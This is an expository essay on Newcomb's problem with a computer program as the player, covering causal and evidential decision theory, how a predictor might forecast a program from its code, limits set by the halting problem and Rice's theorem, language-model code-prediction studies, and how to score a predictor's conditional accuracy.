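# Predicting an agent from its source code in Newcomb's problem, and what follows for betting

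## Newcomb's problem with a program as the player

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when the outcome depends on things the agent does not know. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Before the agent chooses, a predictor forecasts the choice. It puts the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects one-boxing and leaves that box empty if it expects two-boxing. The agent knows these rules and knows that the predictor is usually right, but does not know what the prediction was.

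| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick heard the puzzle at a cocktail party from a friend he shared with Newcomb, according to Slate's *Thinking inside the boxes* (2002). *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) reports that Newcomb himself said he would take only the opaque box; Benford had worked with him. Nozick found that nearly everyone thinks the answer is obvious, but that "these people seem to divide almost evenly on the problem", as people still do.

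### The game as a sequence of steps

In Nozick's problem, the player is a person. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, explicitly requires the participants in the standard problem to be human beings and not AIs. In his version, the predictor examines a participant, fills the boxes, and only then lets the participant into a room with pen, paper and ample time to think. The order matters because any thinking done before the boxes are filled could still influence what goes into them.

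With a program in the participant's place, the examination can be complete. A code-reading predictor has the agent's entire program and forecasts from it. The game then runs like this:

1. A programmer finishes the code, and nobody alters it afterwards.
2. The predictor reads the code, runs copies of it if that helps, and settles on a forecast.
3. The predictor fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, according to the forecast.
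4. The program runs. Its input describes the rules and the payoffs, and its output is either "one box" or "both boxes".
5. An operator opens what the program has picked and pays out the money.

The input at step 4 never includes the forecast. If it did, a programmer could write code that outputs the opposite of the forecast it receives, and no predictor could be right about that code. There would also be no dispute over what to choose, since a player who knows what is in the opaque box has no reason to leave $1,000 behind. Only this round counts, and money matters to the program only in the sense that its author wrote it to rank outcomes by dollars.

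Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, draws the causal structure of the problem as a diagram that fits the program well. There is no arrow from the act to the prediction, because the prediction comes earlier, or from the prediction to the act, because the agent is unaware of it. Arrows run from the agent's decision theory to both. A program's decision theory is part of its code, which shapes the prediction at step 2 and the output at step 4, so the two can agree almost perfectly although neither influences the other.

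### Two ways of weighing an act

Two rules for choosing part company here. Both score an act by averaging its payoffs over the possible predictions, and they differ in the weights. A credence is an agent's own degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Write Cr(s) for the credence that the predictor made prediction s, and Cr(s | a) for the credence in s given that the agent takes act a. Causal decision theory (CDT), the rule that weighs an act only by what it would bring about, holds the prediction fixed:

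CDT value of a = Σₛ Cr(s) × payoff(a, s)

Evidential decision theory (EDT), the rule that weighs an act by the outcomes to be expected given that the agent takes it, lets the act count as evidence about the prediction:

EDT value of a = Σₛ Cr(s | a) × payoff(a, s)

CDT's weights come from a proposal in a 1972 letter by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. Stalnaker suggested weighting each outcome by the probability of a conditional, such as "if the agent were to take one box, the prediction would have been one-boxing." Since the act has no effect on the prediction, this conditional is as probable as the statement that the prediction was one-boxing. The same is true of the conditional about taking both boxes. In this problem, the weights are therefore the same whichever act the agent is considering.

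Suppose the player's credence that the million is in the box is p. Under CDT, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000p dollars and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000 dollars. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so the player can choose without knowing p or how good the predictor is. This is the dominance argument, which the table also shows, since the lower cell in each column exceeds the upper one by $1,000.

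EDT does need a figure for accuracy. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers a player who is 95% confident that the prediction matches their choice, whichever choice they make. One-boxing is then worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. This is the expected-value argument for one-boxing, and with these payoffs it still holds for a far less accurate predictor.

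Defenders of two-boxing illustrate dominance with an example that the textbook also gives. A friend of yours helped to prepare the boxes and knows what is inside. Whether the opaque box is empty or full, the friend wants you to take both boxes, because you then get the thousand in addition to whatever the opaque box holds. You therefore know the friend's advice without hearing it. The same argument applies at step 4. An engineer who has looked into the box and wants the program to earn as much as possible from here on will hope for the output "both boxes", whatever the engineer saw.

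EDT has the awkward consequence that a player will pay a large sum to avoid free information. Suppose the predictor threatens to reveal the contents of the opaque box unless the player pays 100,000. A player who sees the contents will take both boxes, and two-boxing is correlated with an empty box, so at 95% accuracy the expected payoff from looking is 51,000. The expected payoff from paying to stay ignorant and then one-boxing is 850,000 after the fee.

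The argument for taking one box is the record of past players. Those who took one box mostly left with a million, and those who took both mostly left with a thousand. Two-boxers reply, using the textbook's comparison, that business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but flying business class did not make them rich. On this view, one-boxers were lucky in the options they faced. This reply is fair when applied to a single act at the moment of choosing, but weaker when applied to programs, because the one-boxing program's own code gave it better options. Anyone who writes a program for this game, knowing that a competent predictor will read it, has a financial reason to write one that takes one box.

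Defenders of CDT can grant this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction, but irrational to one-box when the time comes. Sjölander formally separates the disposition from the act. He asks how well a population would do if someone imposed a given decision theory on all its members. A population of CDT agents earns less than a population of EDT agents when the theory fully determines the prediction and more when the theory has no effect on it, though the CDT agents take both boxes in both cases.

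### Are there really two problems?

In 2013 a commenter called incogn argued on the discussion forum LessWrong that the whole dispute comes from a badly worded question. The problem is usually stated with a perfect predictor and a player who is free to choose after the prediction. Incogn held that these two claims are inconsistent unless we add a further assumption, such as backwards causation, and proposed considering them one at a time.

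In this version of Newcomb's problem, the player submits code that chooses between one-boxing and two-boxing, and makes no later choice. The predictor is still perfect, but is now a computer engineer who can read the code and test-run it as often as he likes before filling the boxes. One-boxing code earns $1,000,000 and two-boxing code earns $1,000. Submitting one-boxing code is the better option under both CDT and EDT, because the submission causes the prediction.

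If the player still chooses after the prediction, but a bug makes the predictor base its forecast on somebody else, whose choice has no correlation with the player's, then the player's act is no evidence about the prediction. Cr(s | a) equals Cr(s), so the two formulas above become the same and both recommend two boxes. According to incogn, one-boxers have the submitted code in mind and two-boxers have the forecast about a stranger in mind, so the disagreement disappears once the problem specifies which case applies.

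Wolpert and Benford had already published a more technical version of this diagnosis. They write the joint probability of the choice y and the prediction g in two ways. In the first, P(y, g) = P(g | y)P(y), the player picks the probability of each choice and the predictor picks how forecasts depend on choices. This leads to one-boxing. In the second, P(y, g) = P(y | g)P(g), the player picks a probability for each choice that doesn't depend on the prediction, and the predictor picks only how often to forecast each option. This leads to two-boxing. Wolpert and Benford prove that the two games are incompatible. For example, if a predictor is right 90% of the time about either choice and a player one-boxes half the time, the player one-boxes in 90% of the rounds with a one-boxing forecast and 10% of the rounds with a two-boxing forecast. The choice therefore varies with the prediction, which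 contradicts the assumption of the second game.

The proof is sound, but the clash disappears if the player takes the same option every time, because a constant choice cannot vary with anything. A deterministic program, whose output follows from its code and input alone, is such a player. Wolpert and Benford note that a player limited to the two constant choices does better by always taking one box, which is again advice about what sort of player to be.

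Neal objects more generally that treating the prediction as statistically independent of the choice discards the feature that defines the problem, which is that the predictor has some skill. Two-boxers don't need to treat it that way. A forecast can be strong evidence about a choice even though the choice can't affect it, and CDT uses Cr(s) instead of Cr(s | a) precisely for cases where the two differ. This seems right, and it counts against incogn's second case as an account of what two-boxers believe, because they can accept that the predictor read their code correctly and still take both boxes.

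Incogn also argued that if prediction and choice always match, two of the four cells in the table can never occur. Removing them leaves a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,000, and any theory recommends taking the $1,000,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to a view of this kind that the one-boxer is certain to receive the million but would have done better still by taking both boxes. Removing the cells removes the comparison on which CDT relies, so it cannot show that CDT recommends one box. Another participant in the LessWrong exchange made the same objection. CDT evaluates an act by changing only the act and keeping everything upstream of it fixed. A model that changes the prediction along with the act may be a good model, but it is not CDT.

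### The output still has to come from somewhere

Incogn's final argument was that decision theory does not apply at step 4. The code is fixed by then and only one output is possible, so advising the program would be like advising billiard balls. If there is a decision to make, it should come before the predictor reads the code. This view is close to the starting point of theories that evaluate the program instead of the act.

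Some of a program's options can be better than others even though its code determines which one it takes. A chess program's next move follows from its code and the position on the board, but the program still has to search for a good move. People often respond to puzzles about programs by saying that the player has no free will or only follows its code. Both claims are true of a program, but they settle very little. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) describes people who dismiss Newcomb's problem because a predictable player has no free will, and who try to escape another betting puzzle by pointing out that a program "simply does whatever its code determines".

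This was the reply that incogn received. The output at step 4 is already determined, but the program does not have it until the computation is done, and the computation has to follow some rule. The post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, also from LessWrong, puts the reader in the program's position. You have your own source code S and a string X that contains all your memories and sensory data, and you must choose an output string Y. "Run S" is not an acceptable answer. It would fail as a general method because a program that began by running a full copy of itself to learn its own output would start a copy that did the same, without end. The program therefore still has to compare its options, even though it has its source code.

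Splitting the problem into two cases shows where the disagreement lies but does not resolve it. Hardly anyone disputes which code to submit to a competent predictor, or what to do about a forecast that concerns a stranger. People disagree about which rule a program should use to compute its output when a predictor has already read that rule and the money is already in place. Programmers cannot avoid this question by moving the decision to step 1, because at step 1 they have to decide which rule to write.

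How much the rule matters depends first on whether the predictor can beat chance, since it can have a program's code and still not know what the program will output. A predictor may also do well on one option and badly on the other, so we need to decide how to measure its skill. We need that measure before we can say what the program should output against a predictor that sometimes errs. Anyone who can forecast a program can also offer it bets, so we also need to know which bets it should take.

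## Whether reading the code gives better-than-chance prediction

If a deterministic program halts, meaning that it eventually stops with an output, a predictor with its full code can forecast that output by running a copy on the input the program will receive. The code and input determine every step, so the original will give the same output as the copy. The forecast is right every time, whichever option the program takes, and the predictor doesn't need to understand the program's reasoning.

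### Running a copy

The method depends on five conditions:

- The predictor has the complete code, including any libraries and data files that the program loads.
- It has the exact input.
- It has enough computing time to finish the run before it must fill the box.
- The program draws on no source of randomness hidden from the predictor.
- The forecast does not reach the program before the program chooses.

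The copy has to receive exactly the same input as the original will. If the inputs differed at all, even in the date, a programmer could write code that takes one box in the test and two in the real game. With identical inputs, the program cannot tell from its input whether it is the copy or the original. Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction of people would also require simulating their thoughts, and that a person could not tell whether they were the one being simulated.

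*On the Existence of Weak One-Way Functions* (2016) uses the standard computer science result that a general-purpose machine can imitate t steps of another machine in at most c × t × log t steps, where c depends on the imitated machine but not on its input. For a program that runs for a billion steps, the base-2 logarithm is about 30. A predictor with the same kind of computer as the program can avoid most of this overhead, but unless it finds a shortcut, it still needs about as much time as the program does.

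Leaking the forecast to the program defeats the predictor only if the program does the opposite of the forecast. A program that ignores the forecast stays predictable, and one that follows it makes any forecast come true. Neal notes that a player who sees into the opaque box before choosing could likewise make every forecast wrong or every forecast right.

### Proving what the code outputs

A predictor can also reason about code without running it. For example, a program might examine a trillion chess positions and then output "one box" regardless of what it found. Running it could take days, but someone reading the code can predict the output in a minute, because the search loop ends after a fixed number of passes and the only output instruction is "one box". This reasoning is an informal proof, and a computer can search for formal ones.

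*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, studies programs that predict one another in this way. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the paper's version, each player is a program that receives the other's source code. If both try to predict by simulation, program A runs B, which runs A, and so on, so no run ever finishes.

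The paper's alternative is a program named FairBot. It searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. As long as the axioms are true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

It is not obvious what happens when two FairBots meet, since each acts on a proof about the other. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove, about some statement, "if this statement has a proof, then it is true." The theorem says that the system can then prove the statement itself. The argument runs as follows:

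1. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates".
2. From the code, a proof of A makes B true, and a proof of B makes A true.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part. So if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true.
4. The system can prove step 3, so by Löb's theorem it can prove "A and B".

Both programs find the proof and cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different programming languages.

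FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, though it would earn more by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues construct PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the unconditional cooperator. The second proof search needs an additional axiom stating that the original axioms are consistent, because without it PrudentBot could not prove that an opponent's own search for a proof will fail.

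These programs use an oracle that decides what is provable, which no real computer can do. A practical version checks all proofs up to some length N, and FairBot still cooperates with itself if N is large enough. This takes a lot of computing time because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with N.

LaVictoire and colleagues call their game analogous to Newcomb's problem. A predictor modelled on FairBot would fill the opaque box if and only if it found a proof, no longer than N, that the program takes one box. It would never fill the box for a two-boxer, because true axioms don't prove false statements, but it would leave the box empty for a one-boxer whose shortest proof is longer than N. Every one-boxing program has some proof, since a full record of its run is one. Proof search is less safe for the program that has to choose. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019)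 describes a program that takes $5 when it could have had $10 because it searches for proofs about its own output.

### Statistics on similar agents

A predictor that can't run a program or prove anything about it can compare it with similar agents. In Neal's version, which deals with human players, the predictor sorts players into categories and estimates what share of each category takes one box. One of his example categories is people born in North America who have taken no philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. The same method applies to programs that share an author or a library.

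In his main example, 80% of players belong to a large category in which 5% take one box, and 20% belong to a small category in which 55% do. One-boxers therefore make up 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 15% of all players. The obvious rule is to predict that each player will do what most members of their category do. This rule correctly predicts the one-boxers in the small category, who are 11 of every 15 one-boxers (73.3%), and the two-boxers in the large category, who are 76 of every 85 two-boxers (89.4%).

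Neal wants a predictor that is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, which it can be if it makes some forecasts at random. It forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the small category and for a randomly chosen 13.9% of the large one. It then correctly predicts 77.0% of one-boxers and 77.0% of two-boxers, the highest equal accuracy these categories allow.

| Forecasting rule | Right about one-boxers | Right about two-boxers | Right about all players |
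|---|---|---|---|
| Always forecast two-boxing | 0% | 100% | 85% |
| Follow the majority in each category | 73.3% | 89.4% | 87% |
| Forecast partly at random | 77.0% | 77.0% | 77% |

A predictor that always forecasts two-boxing has no skill, but its overall accuracy is higher than the partly random predictor's. Accuracy therefore needs to be scored separately for each option.

The ceiling depends on the categories. If three categories hold 20%, 30% and 50% of players, and 80%, 10% and 70% of their members, respectively, take one box, the best equal accuracy is 70.7%. If instead all the one-boxers are in a single category that holds 10% of players, and 40% of that category takes one box, the best equal accuracy is 94.1%. To reach it, the predictor has to forecast one-boxing for nearly everyone in that category, even though most of them take both boxes.

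The predictor also needs data, and what people say about a hypothetical game is a poor guide to what they would do with real money. Neal imagines an unscrupulous predictor that stages fake games and bribes witnesses to vouch for its accuracy. If the data support a lower accuracy than the witnesses claimed, it starts again with a lower claim, until the two figures agree. Twenty yes-or-no attributes define more than a million categories, which is too many to manage, but a statistical model that lets attributes interact only in pairs needs just 231 parameters.

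In an experiment published in 1992, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 participants that a program had predicted their choice in a Newcomb problem from their earlier answers about Prisoner's Dilemmas. No such program existed, but they later found a simple rule based on those answers that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers. Neal notes that these figures are probably too high, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on.

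A statistical forecast, unlike one made by running a copy, depends on the player's category, so it gives no further information to a player who knows both the category and the rule. Anyone in the large category above has a 13.9% chance of a one-boxing forecast, whatever they choose. The forecast is therefore right with probability 13.9% if they take one box and 86.1% if they take both. A programmer who knew the rule could exploit this by imitating the style of a family of one-boxing programs and changing only the last line.

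### A program that does the opposite

A program that never receives the forecast may still be able to compute it. Suppose the predictor is deterministic and the programmer has its code. The programmer can then write a contrarian program with these instructions:

1. Assemble the predictor's code and a copy of this program's own code. (Programmers know how to write code that reproduces itself. The technique is called quining.)
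2. Run the predictor on this program and its input, and wait for the forecast.
3. If the forecast is "one box", output "both boxes". If it is "both boxes", output "one box".

Any forecast about this program is wrong. The predictor's accuracy is therefore 0%, worse than a coin toss, even though the program is deterministic and the predictor has all of its code.

If the predictor runs a copy of the program and the program runs a copy of the predictor, they run each other without end, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With time limits, the outcome depends on how much time each has. Suppose the predictor must stop after a million steps and guess if the copy hasn't finished. A contrarian program with a hundred million steps can run the predictor to the end, including its guess, and do the opposite. If the limits are swapped, the predictor can run the copy to its limit and determine exactly what the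 original will do, including whether it runs out of time.

A predictor can also protect itself by keeping its code secret, so that the contrarian can't run it. Tossing a physical coin helps less, because the contrarian can calculate how likely each forecast is and choose the option the predictor is less likely to forecast. This keeps the predictor's accuracy at 50% or below.

Contrarian programs do not necessarily earn much. If the predictor leaves the box empty whenever it is in doubt, the contrarian takes only the empty box and earns nothing. What a program should do if it can simulate its predictor is a question for decision theory and does not affect the point about prediction.

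### What the halting problem and Rice's theorem rule out

Alan Turing's 1936 proof about the halting problem uses the same reversal. The problem is to find a method that determines, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. If such a method existed, we could write a program that applies the method to its own code, loops forever if the answer is "halts", and halts if the answer is "runs forever". Either answer would be false, so no such method exists.

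The same limit applies to predicting whether a player takes one box. For any program Q, we can build a player that first runs Q and then outputs "one box". This player takes one box exactly if Q halts, so a method that could always tell whether a player takes one box would solve the halting problem. More generally, every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. This is Rice's theorem (1953), as stated in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026). A property is semantic if it concerns what a program does rather than how its text looks, non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it, and undecidable if no method gives the correct answer in every case.

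The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs. It leaves open whether a method works for a given program or for all the programs that people actually submit, so some people go too far when they conclude that Newcomb's predictor is impossible if the player is a program. A predictor needs no universal method to forecast a program whose only instruction is to output "one box". Software engineers face the same limit when they check code for endless loops, and Sultan and colleagues describe tools that succeed for many programs but sometimes reach no verdict.

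Rice's theorem also depends on programs that may run forever. *CWM* (2025), a report on a language model trained on records of running code, notes that running a program for a finite time can't show that it never stops. But an operator who has to pay out needs a deadline. Suppose the rules give each program one hour and count a program that hasn't answered by then as two-boxing. A predictor with the same computer and a little more than an hour can then predict every deterministic program's choice correctly by running it until the deadline. Under these rules, Rice's theorem no longer prevents correct prediction, but a lack of computing time still can.

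### A predictor with less computing time than the program

By the time hierarchy theorem, the main theoretical result here, some problems can be solved within a given time limit but not within a sufficiently shorter one. *On the Existence of Weak One-Way Functions* reviews the proof, which again uses a contrarian. The contrarian, a slower machine, reads its input as the code of another machine, runs that machine on the same input for up to t steps, and outputs the opposite. Every machine limited to t steps therefore gives a different output from the contrarian on at least one input.

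A predictor can be wrong on one input among a vast number and still beat chance. *Generic-case complexity, decision problems in group theory and random walks* reports a stronger result, which it credits to Frank Stephan. A program can solve a certain problem in time proportional to the cube of the input's length, but no program can solve it for almost all inputs in time proportional to the length itself. This rules out a fast predictor that is nearly perfect, but not one that is right 90% of the time.

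An algorithm generally has to meet a higher standard in complexity theory than a predictor does in Newcomb's problem. *Average-Case Complexity* calls it absurd to count an algorithm as efficient if it is fast on 70% of inputs and exponentially slow on the other 30%. A predictor that could finish running 70% of programs in time, and tossed a coin for the rest, would still be right 85% of the time.

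A slow program written for the purpose can nevertheless hold fast predictors close to chance. This follows from a standard technique in learning theory, multiplicative weights. Imagine a million games, numbered in the input, and 1,000 deterministic predictors that read the program's code and forecast every game. The program has time to run all of them:

1. It gives each predictor a weight of 1.
2. In each game, it computes all the forecasts and takes the option with less total weight behind it.
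3. It multiplies the weight of each predictor that was right by 1 + η and the weight of each that was wrong by 1 − η, where η is a small number.

The predictors that are right never hold more than half the weight, so the total never rises above its starting value of 1,000. A predictor that has been right c times and wrong w times has weight (1 + η)ᶜ(1 − η)ʷ. This weight is part of the total, so it cannot exceed 1,000. With a suitable η, this limits every predictor's accuracy to 1/2 + √(ln 1,000 / 1,000,000), or about 50.3%. The program needs no memory between games, because it can recompute the earlier games each time.

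So no fast predictor is guaranteed to beat chance against every slower program. But the programs that defeat it are unusual, because they spend most of their time running predictors in order to make them fail. A program that chooses by comparing two expected payoffs needs only a few multiplications, so a predictor has enough time to run it.

### Pseudo-random numbers and physical coins

A program can choose at random in two ways, and the difference matters to a predictor. One is to use a pseudo-random generator, which produces numbers that look random by applying fixed arithmetic to a starting value, the seed. Suppose the program multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3, keeps the remainder after division by 16, and takes one box if the result is even. With a seed of 7, the calculation gives 38 and a remainder of 6, so the program takes one box. If the seed is in the code, the predictor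 can do the same calculation. Real generators use longer formulas, but anyone who has the code and the seed can predict them just as well.

If the program instead takes its seed from a clock at the moment of choice, the seed is part of the input, and the predictor may not have it. A predictor that can narrow the clock reading down to a few values can run the program on each of them. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* makes the general point that unpredictability is relative to the observer. In Neal's example, a human player takes one box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. The player doesn't know the result until they do the sum, but a predictor with a phone book can work it out beforehand.

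If a program chooses using a physical random source such as radioactive decay, the predictor cannot compute the outcome, but it can still read the odds in the code. If the program takes one box with probability p, the best forecast is the more likely option, which is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. For a fair coin that is 50%, however good the predictor is. Neal considers a population in which half the players take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the two groups apart is right 80% of the time, but its forecast carries no information about how an individual player's coin will land. A player with p = 0.8 can deduce that the forecast was one-boxing, and so knows that it is right if the player takes one box and wrong if the player takes both.

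### Whether repetition can raise any accuracy above 50%

One argument in online discussions of the problem is meant to show that Rice's theorem rules out even slightly better-than-chance prediction. A predictor that is right 50.5% of the time could supposedly reach any desired accuracy by repeating its prediction many times and taking the majority answer. On this reasoning, since Rice's theorem rules out a predictor that is always right, it must also rule out the less accurate one.

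This is correct for a predictor that tosses its own coins and has, for every possible program, at least a 50.5% chance of answering correctly. If its attempts are independent, the majority of n attempts is wrong with probability at most exp(−2n × 0.005²), which falls below 1% after about 92,000 attempts. Its owner could even calculate the probability of each answer over all possible coin tosses and always be right by picking the likelier one. Rice's theorem therefore excludes such a predictor.

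In Newcomb's problem, the predictor only has to be right about a large enough share of the players it meets, so it may be wrong about some of them every time. Taking a majority vote over repeated predictions removes only errors that vary between attempts, and a deterministic predictor that misreads a program once will misread it every time.

Neal's two-category example illustrates the difference. The partly random predictor forecasts one-boxing for 13.9% of the large category. If it repeats each forecast many times and goes with the majority, it will forecast two-boxing for everyone in that category. Its overall accuracy rises from 77% to 87%, but its accuracy about one-boxers falls from 77.0% to 73.3%. More repetition doesn't raise overall accuracy further, because the remaining errors are about people who choose differently from most of their category, and repetition adds no information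 about them. A predictor can therefore be right about 50.5% of a population, or 87% of it, without any conflict with Rice's theorem.

### How well language models predict programs from their code

Several recent studies measure how well large language models can predict what a program will do by reading its code. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, models read the Python code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran each strategy to find the correct answer. The best model, o4-mini, classified 88.0% of the strategies correctly when comments and revealing class names had been removed, and 84.2% when the other names in the code had also been replaced with meaningless strings, so it was relying mostly on the logic of the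 code. The models did significantly worse on the 85 strategies that use randomness. The 88.0% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the strategies cooperated in all ten rounds, since a model that always answered "yes" would score exactly that share.

The model in *CWM* scored 87.7% on CruxEval, a test that uses short Python functions. A blind guess at a function's output would almost never be right, so guessing is less of a concern here. *GENSTRAT* (2026) reports that independent readers correctly predicted the moves of 100 game-playing programs, written by a language model, in all 755 sampled situations. But the readers worked from plain-language descriptions of the programs, so this result reflects the clarity of the descriptions more than the ability to predict from code.

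Sultan and colleagues asked models whether each of 2,328 C programs from a 2025 software-verification competition halts on all inputs, a question that is undecidable in general. Of these programs, 65.6% do. The study reports separate F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1, for the programs that halt and those that don't. For halting programs, the score combines the share of a model's "halts" answers that are right with the share of halting programs it identifies. GPT-5 scored 0.98 for halting programs and 0.97 for the others. A model that always answered "halts" would score about 0.79 and 0.

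This is strong evidence that a predictor can do far better than chance on programs that people actually write, even without running them. But the competition's programs are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training, and performance fell as programs got longer. GPT-5 also gave a valid demonstration of an endless run for only 41% of the programs that it correctly said could run forever. When asked ten times about the same program, it contradicted itself for only about 3% of programs, so taking a vote among its answers could not correct any mistakes on the rest. The older GPT-4o scored 0.73 for halting programs, below the 0.79 for always answering "halts", partly because it often answered "unknown", which the study counted as a mistake.

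## Conditional accuracies and why their sum can exceed one

Because a predictor's overall accuracy can be high without any skill, we score it on each option separately. The conditional accuracy for an option is the probability that the prediction is right, given that the agent takes that option. Number the options from 1 to n, and write A for the option the agent takes and G for the one the predictor forecasts. The conditional accuracy for option i is then

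rᵢ = P(G = i | A = i)

and the accuracy sum is S = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ.

Newcomb's problem has two options, so S is the accuracy on one-boxers plus the accuracy on two-boxers. Neal's partly random predictor, which correctly predicts 77.0% of each group, has S = 1.54. Predicting that everyone will two-box gives S = 0 + 1 = 1. A predictor that runs an exact copy of every program has S = 2.

This way of describing a predictor comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) explains that Jeffrey added a second table to the usual table of payoffs, giving the probability of each state of the world given each act. In Newcomb's problem the states are the predictions, so the second table has a row for each choice and a column for each prediction, and the conditional accuracies lie along its diagonal.

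### Why S can be more than 1

Probabilities must add up to 1 if they cover all the possible outcomes of the same situation without overlapping. The entries in each row of Jeffrey's table meet this condition. For example, given that the agent takes one box, the predictor forecast either one box or two, so P(G = 1 | A = 1) + P(G = 2 | A = 1) = 1. S instead takes one entry from each row, and each row assumes a different choice by the agent. Neither entry constrains the other, so their sum can exceed 1. Similarly, a medical test can detect 95% of sick people and clear 90% of healthy people, and these figures add up to 185%.

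Each conditional accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so S lies between 0 and n. It equals n if the predictor is always right and 0 if it is always wrong.

If the prediction and the choice are statistically independent, S is exactly 1. The proof is short:

1. Independence means that the choice carries no information about the forecast, so P(G = i | A = i) = P(G = i) for every option i.
2. Therefore S = P(G = 1) + P(G = 2) + … + P(G = n).
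3. The predictor always forecasts exactly one of the n options, so these probabilities add up to 1.

The agent must take every option with probability above zero, since otherwise one of the conditional accuracies is undefined. Beyond that, it doesn't matter how often the agent takes each option or how the predictor guesses. With six options, S = 1 both for a predictor that rolls a die, which scores 1/6 on each option, and for one that always forecasts option 3, which scores 1 on that option and 0 on the other five.

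With two options, the reverse also holds. If r₁ + r₂ = 1, then r₁, the probability of a one-boxing forecast for someone who takes one box, equals 1 − r₂, the probability of a one-boxing forecast for someone who takes both. The forecast therefore does not depend on the choice.

With three options, S = 1 no longer guarantees that the forecast is independent of the choice. Suppose an agent picks a red, a green or a blue box, each a third of the time. The predictor is always right about red but always predicts blue when the agent picks green, and green when the agent picks blue. Then S = 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, the same as for blind guessing, but anyone who knows about the swap can work out every choice from the forecasts.

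S can also be well above 1 while some of the forecasts are misleading. Suppose the predictor always forecasts red when the agent takes red. When the agent takes green, the predictor forecasts green 40% of the time and blue 60% of the time. When the agent takes blue, the predictor forecasts green half the time and blue half the time. S is then 1 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.9, but a forecast of blue is more probable when the agent takes green than when the agent takes blue.

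Foulle (2025), in *Mathematical Characterization of Better-than-Random Multiclass Models*, therefore sets a stricter test for beating chance. Each forecast must be at least as probable when it is right as when the agent takes any other option. With three options, this gives six inequalities. A predictor that passes the test and is not merely guessing has S above 1, but the example with S = 1.9 fails. Foulle calculates that exactly 90% of the space of possible three-option predictors fails the test, compared with 50% for two options.

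A value of S below 1 is also informative, because independence would have made it exactly 1. With two options, anyone who sees the forecasts can reverse them and get an accuracy sum of 2 − S. Foulle notes that a score below chance in a two-class model usually means somebody accidentally swapped the labels. In Newcomb's problem, it could also mean that the players are contrarian programs, which run the predictor and do the opposite of what it forecasts. The predictor can't fix this by reversing its own forecasts, because the programs would then run the altered predictor and do the opposite of its new forecasts. But a bystander whose code the programs don't have can reverse the forecasts and be right every time.

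The LessWrong commenter Incogn brought up the sum S to reject the idea that anyone who accepts CDT must believe that S is 1. The idea probably comes from confusing the conditional accuracies with CDT's weights, P(G = 1) and P(G = 2), which add up to 1. A CDT agent can use those weights and still believe that S is close to 2.

### John and the cab

Incogn illustrated the sum with a man called John, who has never understood how the days of the week follow one another. On workdays a cab arrives in the morning and takes him to work, and if no cab comes, he stays at home. Before the cab is due, a predictor has to forecast what he will do that day. It knows that people generally work on weekdays and not at weekends, but not which days are public holidays. After a year, John finds a conditional accuracy of 1.00 for going to work and 0.85 for staying at home, so S is 1.85.

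Incogn gave no counts, but these figures would result from a year in which John works on 243 days and stays at home on 104 weekend days and 18 weekday holidays. The predictor wrongly expects him to work on all 18 holidays.

| | Forecast "work" | Forecast "home" | Total days | Conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John goes to work | 243 | 0 | 243 | 1.00 |
| John stays at home | 18 | 104 | 122 | 0.85 |
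| Total days | 261 | 104 | 365 | |

The predictor is right on 347 of 365 days, or 95%. A predictor that always predicted "work" would be right on 243 days, or 67%, but its S would be only 1 + 0 = 1. Another participant objected that John makes no real choice, because the cab determines what he does. That may be a good reason not to draw conclusions about rational choice from the example, but it doesn't affect how we measure the predictor.

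Overall accuracy can also hide real skill. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, gives the example of a model that classifies 60 positive and 40 negative cases. It gets 30 of the positive cases and 28 of the negative ones right, so its overall accuracy is 58%, slightly worse than the 60% it would get by calling every case positive. But S is 0.50 + 0.70 = 1.20, so its answers carry some information.

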